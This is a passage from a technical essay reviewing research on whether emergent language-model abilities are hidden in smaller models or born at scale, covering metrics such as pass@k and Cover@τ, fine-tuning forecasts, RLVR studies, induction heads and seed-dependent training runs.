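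If so, a small model's rare successes and a large model's frequent ones may come from different circuits, contrary to the resolution account, in which both use the same method. This still wouldn't be a birth, because the calculation assumes that every circuit already has some success rate in the smallest model. The evidence is thin, and Hu and colleagues call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. Each task had only 20 questions, and a curve for two circuits has more adjustable numbers than a curve for one, so it should fit better even if the hypothesis is wrong.

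On the other three tasks, at least one of the two smallest models had no measurable success rate, even with up to 100,000 tries on each of 20 questions. A model with a true success rate of one in ten million would probably get nothing right in two million tries, so even a search this large can't establish that an ability is absent.

### Forecasts from weaker models

Researchers can also get more detail by testing more models than a single family offers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto pooled 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

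They could not simply plot the models by training compute, because some families get much more out of the same compute than others. They used scores on eight standard benchmarks instead. Three numbers, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, each a weighted combination of the benchmark scores, captured about 97% of the variation between models. $S_1$ alone, which works as a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. The researchers then related these numbers to a model's accuracy $a$ on a new task:

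$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \beta_0$$

The result is an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero, rises, and levels off near 1.

Ruan and colleagues applied this to four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of the other 30. Many of those 47 models were already good at arithmetic, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute for the arithmetic tasks. Predictions based on benchmark scores were much more accurate than those based on compute, and often located the rise even when the curve was fitted to models that did only slightly better than chance.

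The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024. That September they tested the curves on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the curves still predicted the results well. This makes it unlikely that they had merely tuned the method to the earlier models.

These forecasts undermine the claim that nobody could predict such abilities from weaker models. They are weaker evidence on whether those models already had the abilities. The formula cannot produce an accuracy of exactly zero, so it doesn't test whether a model's accuracy was zero. And if a mechanism for subtraction formed only in models with a certain level of general ability, scores on other benchmarks could forecast its arrival in the same way.

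### Repeated sampling and luck

PassUntil keeps sampling until the model succeeds. A more common measure, pass@k, fixes the number of samples at $k$ and asks how likely it is that at least one will be correct. If a model's success rate on a question is $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 0.001, pass@1 is 0.001, pass@100 is about 0.10, and pass@1000 is about 0.63. In practice, testers draw $n$ answers, count the number $c$ that are correct, and estimate

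$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ is the fraction of possible sets of $k$ answers, drawn from the $n$ sampled, that contain at least one correct answer. Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@64 of about 0.44.

Researchers who train models to reason often use pass@k to test whether training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k for several values of $k$ up to 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For instance, training might make a model more reliable on problems it already solved fairly often but eliminate its rare successes on harder ones.

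Pass@k is an imperfect test of the resolution account because the usual check covers only the final answer, and bad reasoning can lead to a correct one. Some papers still treat it as a test of what a model can do. *AGPO* (2026) notes that recent work has widely adopted it as a measure of the boundary of a model's reasoning ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as directly testing whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere among the model's possible outputs.

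The risk of rewarding luck grows with $k$. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guesser has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@256 of about 23%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a $k$ between 2 and 32. But no single range is right for every test, because on questions with four options, a blind guesser reaches 90% at $k = 8$.

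*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Suppose model A has a success rate of 90% on 10 of 100 problems and 0% on the rest, while model B has a success rate of 1% on all 100.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 9% | 1% |
| pass@256 | 10% | 92% |
| Cover@0.5 | 10% | 0% |

At $k = 256$, model B seems far more capable, but random guessing among 100 possible answers would do just as well. Cover@0.5 shows that B isn't dependable on any of the problems.

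*Beyond Pass@k* also proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that a larger $k$ puts more of the weight on low thresholds. At $k = 256$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%. As $k$ grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success. This is the bare success sense of having a capability, which even a random guesser satisfies.

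A Cover@τ threshold of 0.5 would be too strict for the dispute about small models, because the resolution account is about abilities that rarely succeed. A threshold just above the success rate of guessing on each question would be better. It would exclude blind guessing, but it still couldn't show that a model used the same method as a larger one.

### Smooth scores without the ability

A score can also improve smoothly while the ability itself is missing. Token edit distance gives partial credit for a sum, so a model could steadily raise its score by learning how long the answer should be and then estimating its first digits, without being able to carry a 1. Similarly, the average over a whole test could rise smoothly even if the ability to solve each type of question appeared suddenly, but at a different model size for each type.

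A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns probability 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If the model spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and it answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

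They followed this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they first measured the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the correct answer. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between that logarithm and training compute was above 0.75. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. The correlations weakened further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score did not restore them, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

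This partly supports the resolution account, because a model's grasp of the correct answer may be improving while its multiple-choice score stays flat. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probability of the wrong options usually rises with compute. A model may just be learning what a plausible answer looks like, and so giving more probability to every option. That weakens the evidence from Wei and colleagues' six emergent tasks, because the loss on the correct answer may have improved early without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

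### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, challenges the idea that the choice of metric explains emergence. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. When they plotted each score against training loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

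On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token is about 0.11.

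Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but they argue this was not real progress. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, and above the loss threshold their models did no better than that. A model that always puts all its probability on one option, and is right a quarter of the time, averages 1.5. It could halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA therefore need the same comparison with guessing before they count as evidence of early ability. The metric explanation also has difficulty explaining some experiments outside multiple-choice exams that repeat a training run with different seeds, because the split between successful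 and failed runs persists under continuous scores.

The threshold is good evidence that the metric alone doesn't explain the exam results, but weaker evidence for the birth account. Du and colleagues did not report continuous scores for the maths problems, where guessing almost never works and exact match could have hidden rare successes. PassUntil would be a natural way to look for them. On the exams, averaging over more than fifty subjects could also hide a small gain in one or two. The shared value of 2.2 is also less surprising because the four tasks are two kinds of task, each in two languages.

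Average loss is also an imprecise measure of what a model has learned. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned a pattern such as addition while still predicting the rest of its training text badly. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their mixture of text and way of dividing it into tokens, so one can't tell from another model's loss whether it has the ability.

Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Under this definition, the birth account would allow a small model to acquire an ability if longer training or better data lowered its loss enough, whereas the 2022 definition attributes the lack of that ability to the model's size. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more and better-filtered text, can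 outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training compute.

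## Capabilities hidden by task format or missing practice

A small model may also fail an ordinary test because the test hides its capability, and this too can make scores jump as models grow. Suppose a small model adds correctly 80% of the time when it understands the question, but understands one particular wording only 5% of the time. It scores 4% on a test that uses that wording. A larger model that adds no better but understands the wording 90% of the time scores 72%.

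### Easier and harder tests of the same ability

Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether these demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way:

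| Ability | Example | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the correct option a higher probability than the other options |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Give $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer |
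| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Give the word a high probability after a prompt that asks which word comes next | Give the word a high probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | "That chair" against "that chairs" | Answer a question about which sentence is more grammatical | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

The 13 models came from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. None had been fine-tuned. For word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two tests as the difference in the log probability of the right word. For the other abilities, they used the difference in log odds, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is accuracy. A model that scores 20% on the harder test and 50% on the easier one has a gap of 1.39, while one that scores 80% and 90% has a gap of 0.81.

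The gap shrank as models grew for analogies ($z = 2.63$, $p = 0.009$), word prediction ($t = 7.65$, $p = 0.005$) and, less clearly, grammar ($z = 2.00$, $p = 0.046$). For reflective reasoning the trend was not statistically significant. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence that the gap shrinks, not how much it shrinks, and Hu and Frank report the gap sizes only in graphs. Among the Pythia models the gap stayed roughly flat on most tasks, perhaps because they had trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

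Hu and Frank also tested ten training checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogies and word prediction. On both tasks, the gap shrank during training ($z = 2.64$, $p = 0.008$ and $t = 24.4$, $p < 0.0001$). In word prediction, the probability the model directly assigned to the last word soon levelled off at a high value, while its predictions in reply to a question kept improving.

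### Purer or only more lenient

Hu and Frank argue that a less demanding test is a purer measure of an ability, not a more lenient one. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, but turning a sum into a story about apples adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

This is convincing for grammar and word prediction. Guessing would score 50% on either grammar test, and both word-prediction tests measure the probability of the same word. The tests differ only in the question around the task, so lenient scoring can't explain the gap. But the grammar result is weak, because the Pythia and OLMo models of every size did no better than chance when asked which sentence was grammatical, so their gap had little room to shrink.

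The case for a hidden capability is weaker on the two reasoning tasks. Hu and Frank acknowledge that choosing the right answer takes less precise probabilities than producing it. A model that guesses is right half the time when choosing between two options, but almost never when writing the answer. A model with no ability would therefore show a very large gap, which would shrink as larger models learned the task. The birth account also predicts this pattern. On reflective reasoning, the smallest Pythia model's gap was infinite, which happens when a model writes no correct answers.

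The small models' choices on the reflective questions also do not look like the result of reflection. They slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other answers to both. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The small models may have done well only because they had not yet learned to favor it.

Where masking is real, the tested ability was present in smaller models than the scores suggested. The larger models may still have acquired a new ability, answering questions about sentences, which could itself have first appeared at some scale.

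### Reasoning states moved into a direct answer

Telling a model to answer without showing its working can also hide an ability. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two models on 25 reasoning tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% with this instruction and 69% when it wrote out its reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 52% and 77%.

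They then patched activations from the written reasoning into the direct answer. They recorded the model's hidden state (the activations in one layer) at each token of its written reasoning. They ran the same question again with the instruction to answer directly, replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one of the recorded states, and let the model continue.

On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer when patched in, so patching in a random state did worse than leaving the direct prompt alone. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then rotated the prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% for LLaMA and 86% for Qwen, with answers of about 19 tokens instead of 197 and 245.

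This is weaker evidence of masking than it appears from the numbers, because sorting the states into successes and failures requires the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, the direction could just push the model towards "True". When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions across all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than with the ordinary direct prompt, as one would expect if each direction mostly carried the answer to its own question.

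The arithmetic tasks are better evidence. LLaMA solved 0.4% of multistep arithmetic problems when told to answer directly. With the rotated state, it wrote about 55 tokens of working and did at least as well as the 66% it scored with full written reasoning. The intervention seems to have made the model calculate despite the instruction, using an ability it already had. But both models are similar in size, so the experiment doesn't show whether smaller models have more of their abilities masked.

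### Fine-tuning on the task

A model may also need practice. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tested each one before and after training it on a task. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pretraining loss $L$, the loss at the end of a checkpoint's original training. They described each curve by

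$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

The score stays at a floor $B$ until the loss falls to $E$, the point of emergence, then rises linearly with slope $A$.

Fine-tuning raised the loss at which models begin to succeed, so weaker models could do the task. More training examples raised it further, and the shift was the same for all three model sizes at the same loss. On CoLA, every checkpoint in the study succeeded after training on the full set of examples. On MMLU and GSM8K, checkpoints weaker than a certain threshold still failed after fine-tuning.

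Snell and colleagues used the shift to forecast where models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, $D$, and fitted

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and compared the result with the larger models.

| Task | Error in the predicted loss | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
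|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |

Snell and colleagues allowed a maximum error of 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the typical probability of the next token. The forecasts are impressive for models at or near the floor, but they were sensitive to the data. When Snell and colleagues left out the three smallest sets of fine-tuning examples, the error on CoLA rose to 1.5.

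They also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved just 0.16% of them. They forecast that models trained like Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This forecast is untested because no such model exists.

### Whether practice reveals or creates an ability

The forecasts work equally well whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or creates a new one, and Snell and colleagues don't settle which it does. Even if fine-tuning creates the ability, stronger models may need less practice because they start with better components of it.

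A result from Snell and colleagues favours the view that fine-tuning reveals capabilities a model already has. They used the most restricted form of LoRA, a method that limits how much fine-tuning can change. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, this form specifies the change with 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. On MMLU, it moved the point of emergence about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. It's easier to see how such a limited change could redirect an existing mechanism than how it could build a complex one, although 8,000 numbers in each of many grids still leaves a lot of room for learning.

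The results from prompting favour creation. Giving a model five worked examples instead of none barely moved the point of emergence on MMLU. Snell and colleagues trained a prefix, a short sequence of artificial tokens, for the task while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. The prefix barely moved the point of emergence either, though it improved models already past the threshold. If weaker models had the ability and lacked only suitable instructions, it should have helped them too. However, the prefix was only eight tokens long, because longer ones made training unstable, and the study did not test prompts with hundreds of examples.

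Looking inside the model would give more direct evidence than scores. If fine-tuning reveals an ability, researchers should find a working mechanism in the original model and see the fine-tuned model use it. If fine-tuning creates the ability, essential parts of the mechanism should appear only during fine-tuning. Scores alone need careful controls because fine-tuning also teaches shortcuts. On GSM8K, for example, a model can get 2.6% by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

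### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the original model

Researchers have argued over the same question in the more prominent case of training "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples several solutions to a problem and a program checks their final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

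Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. The trained models did better on the first try, but given enough tries the original models caught up and usually overtook them. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 competition problems kept out of training, the results were:

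| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline isn't inevitable. One of the six training algorithms they compared reached a pass@256 of 69.7% on the same problems.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the original models had reached the right answers by luck. For GSM8K questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, they read every solution that ended in the right answer. The original model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. In a 30-problem competition, the original model solved 23 problems within the allotted tries, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

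By contrast, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that it can teach a model new ways of reasoning. Training methods may therefore differ in whether they create a capability or bring out one the model already had.

The best reply concerns the measure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that RLVR typically samples only about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

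$$1-(7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which can eliminate rare successes on other problems. So a falling average could hide new abilities. In their own experiment, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

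This shows that a decline in pass@256 is poor evidence that nothing was gained, but it doesn't show that the gains were new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. When all eight samples are wrong, training can only discourage wrong solutions. If that is enough to make a problem solvable, the model may well have been able to solve it before, though very rarely.

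Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features, or interpretable patterns in the activations, whose measured role in reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. It concludes that RLVR built them from scratch. But features that were present early on and too weak to measure would produce the same result, just as a score of zero can hide a weak capability.

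Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach the opposite conclusion from 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect the errors from its activations. The probes for one type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), with no clear trend. Meanwhile, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

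These results fit the view that training improved the model's choice of answer and left its reasoning unchanged, but the evidence is limited. The rise in pass@256 amounts to three more problems out of 128. The earliest checkpoint came 200 steps into RLVR, so the results would not show any earlier change. The model's ability to register planted errors stayed constant, but the rest of its reasoning may still have changed.

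### From one model to models of different sizes

RLVR doesn't change a model's parameter count, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about scale. But they show that a first-try score can badly understate what a model can do. The Qwen model in the table solved 10% of the problems on its first try and 69% within 256 tries.

However, this does not show that small models have the abilities of large ones. RLVR starts with a trained network and uses feedback only on whether each solution was right. A larger model starts from random parameters and learns from an enormous amount of text, including worked solutions, which makes its training more like distillation. Distillation did seem to add abilities, so added scale might too, even if RLVR only makes existing abilities reliable. A more informative test would compare original models of different sizes to see whether the small one, given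 many tries, can solve the problems that the large one solves on its first try.

In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026), the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on model size. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.7% after reinforcement learning and 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, while a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6% after reinforcement learning and 49.2% after fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the small model wrote too few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. That shortage could occur under either account. If a model's success rate is one in 1,000, a batch of eight samples will contain a correct solution less than 1% of the time, so reinforcement learning would rarely have anything to reinforce even though the model had the ability.

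*LUMOS* (2026) reports a different pattern in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest scored 74.3% on GSM8K test questions after reinforcement learning and 17.8% after fine-tuning. This gap was substantially smaller in the largest model. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning builds reasoning ability in smaller models but only makes larger ones more efficient at finding answers. The gap could also have narrowed because fine-tuning worked better in the largest model, which, according to the paper, relied less on memorised examples.

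## Mechanisms that form abruptly, in some training runs and not others

The best evidence for the birth account comes from researchers who look inside networks as they train. They have found tasks that depend on a particular part of the network, which either forms quickly or never forms. Others have trained the same model hundreds of times with different random seeds and found that only some runs learn an ability. Strict scoring and awkward prompts can still hide an ability that a small model has.

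### Induction heads

The copy head in the repetition example is what researchers call an induction head. An induction head uses the record left by a previous-token head in an earlier layer to find where the current token appeared before, then makes the token that followed it more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability.

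This time the next word is "Potter", and the model predicts it less well than it did before induction heads formed. The mistake is informative because the rule would produce it. The rule also works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely (copying). Heads do both to varying degrees, so the definition has no perfectly sharp boundary.

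Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to see when the heads form. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, since a model that uses context well should do better later in the passage. The difference in loss was under 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss.

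One-layer models never went through this change. A head attends by comparing the current token with each earlier token. That comparison can reflect what came before an earlier token only if a head in a previous layer has recorded it, and a one-layer model has no previous layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the design so that a head could use the token before each earlier token directly. One-layer models then made the same improvement, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of context.

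The one-layer models are the clearest example of a smaller model that lacks a mechanism. Their design rules out induction heads, so sampling more answers would not reveal any. But the size limit is very low, since all the models with two or more layers formed the heads. Most did so in the same window of training, though this may be partly because nearly all the models read the same text in the same order. The results therefore support birth during training much better than birth at some large size. The evidence that induction heads account for most use of context is also weaker for large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments.

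### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if abilities appear suddenly, because it averages over a huge number of small jumps. On this hypothesis, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

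They assume that the frequency with which text calls for the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a model that has learned the first $n$ of them has a loss of

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after learning them all. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This gives the birth account a precise form: a small model has none of the quanta beyond its place on the list.

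Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles, each asking whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The most common puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the 100th most common. As the researchers trained wider networks, the overall loss followed a power law, but each puzzle had a rough size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting parameters influenced which puzzles a network learned.

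The results were less clear on real text, where Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta that models learn at different sizes. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it can attribute a sharp curve to one quantum and a smooth curve to many. They also acknowledge that losses on real text don't form the two clusters one would expect if each token depended on a single quantum.

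According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other explanations for the order in which models learn skills, including that some skills are prerequisites for others. It also cites work in which measuring loss separately for groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden in the average. The hypothesis therefore shows that smooth loss is compatible with capability birth, but not that any particular ability formed this way.

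### From near zero to 0.6 between two checkpoints

The Pythia study by Baherwani and colleagues provides more direct evidence about particular abilities. For each run, they gave the model a prompt $x$ with one correct next token $y^*$. They say the capability has emerged if that token is the model's most probable answer at the final checkpoint:

$$\arg\max_{y}\, p(y \mid x) = y^*$$

All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded on the repetition prompt, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

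*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. The change may still have been less sudden than it looks. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are separated by about 2 billion tokens of training text. Also, if the probability had first risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, both values would look like zero beside 0.6.

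Three other tasks followed a similar pattern: completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out who received something. In the last task, a sentence mentions John and Mary, and the model has to predict that John gave the object to Mary. In one model, a relevant attention head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the model solved this task and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards. The head seems to have corrected an existing attention pattern rather than formed a new one, which is closer to the resolution account.

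A single prompt is also a narrow basis for saying that a model has an ability. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. They suspect that a model may learn how to copy before it learns when to copy. To check whether the prompts relied on the same mechanism, they compared the 16 most influential heads for one copying prompt with those for another. The two sets shared about six heads on average, compared with one or two expected by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. However, the comparison included only runs that solved all the copying prompts, which excluded three of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. Those three had solved the original repetition prompt, so they had the capability by the single-prompt definition even though they couldn't solve every similar prompt.

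### What patching the attention patterns shows

When Baherwani and colleagues patched a head, they changed only where it looked. A head's output is the product $SV$ of its attention pattern $S$ and a table $V$ of the information it can collect from each token. They gave the last unsuccessful checkpoint the pattern $S'$ from the first successful one, so that the head produced

$$S'V$$

The values in $V$ and all the later layers still came from the earlier checkpoint. After testing every head separately, they selected the 16 whose new patterns most raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token of the prompt, which is common and has little to do with the task. Patching the selected heads together recovered most of the improvement, and patching more of them generally recovered more.

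This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint failed because its attention was in the wrong place. But the patch works only if a head that attends to the 9 collects the token's identity and later layers turn that information into a prediction. The earlier checkpoint could already do both, so the jump happened when a missing part formed. The capability as a whole was born then only in the sense that it couldn't work without that part.

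The patch also helps the model a good deal, because an attention pattern recorded on a prompt shows where in that prompt the answer is, and the earlier checkpoint no longer has to find it. A copying head whose attention is fixed on the 9 could produce a 9 without having any method for choosing where to look. The researchers also selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which may make the patch look more effective than it would be on a new prompt.

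The experiment also does not show what a small model lacks if it never learns the task. The two checkpoints come from the same run and are only 1,000 steps apart, so they probably have most things in common. A 14-million-parameter model that fails at the end of training might be missing only the attention pattern, or other parts as well.

### Why attention patterns can be hard to learn

Experiments on simpler tasks help explain why a model might take so long to find the right pattern. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. The first answer was just the first number in the list. The model soon learned to copy that number, but it made little progress on the sums before its loss suddenly fell.

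Gopalani and Hu could work out the ideal attention pattern for this task, so they could test whether learning it was the obstacle. When they multiplied the attention on the relevant inputs by ten from the start of training, the model learned faster, and when they reduced it, the model learned more slowly. When they gave a new model the finished attention pattern and trained the remaining parts from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the finished versions of other parts, such as the layers that do the arithmetic, made little difference. The change was still more gradual than the drop in loss, because attention to the relevant inputs had been increasing before the drop.

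Baherwani and colleagues varied how hard the pattern was to find. In one of their tasks, a model reads 16 bits and produces 16 more, each of which depends on a fixed set of the inputs. There is only one possible set if each output depends on all 16 inputs, but there are 560 if it depends on three and 12,870 if it depends on eight. Patterns involving about half the inputs, where there are the most possible sets, were the hardest to learn. In another task, models had to look at three neighbouring cells in a row. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they began to improve after about 100 when the researchers steered attention towards the right cells.

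These results suggest why larger models learn such abilities more reliably. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, and *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares each head to a lottery ticket, because a model with more heads has more chances to find the right pattern. But size alone isn't enough. On the task with 16 bits, a one-layer model succeeded reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it in 10,000 steps.

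The blog post leaves open whether small models are unable to represent the patterns or just inefficient at finding them. For the repetition task, the failed runs at some sizes must have been inefficient, since other runs with the same number of parameters formed the mechanism. At a size where all ten runs failed, it would be harder to tell, because even if each run had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about 5% of the time.

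### The same training, hundreds of times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more runs to study this variation. They trained small transformers to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, with 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. For counting, the longest training examples had length 30 and the test examples had length 60. For addition, these lengths were 35 and 40, and the models wrote the answer in reverse and had markers to help them line up the digits.

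At many sizes, the results were bimodal, meaning they clustered around two separate values. Some runs handled the longer problems well and others did badly, with few in between. This was not simply a product of exact-match scoring. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which can change smoothly, and averaged it over the test:

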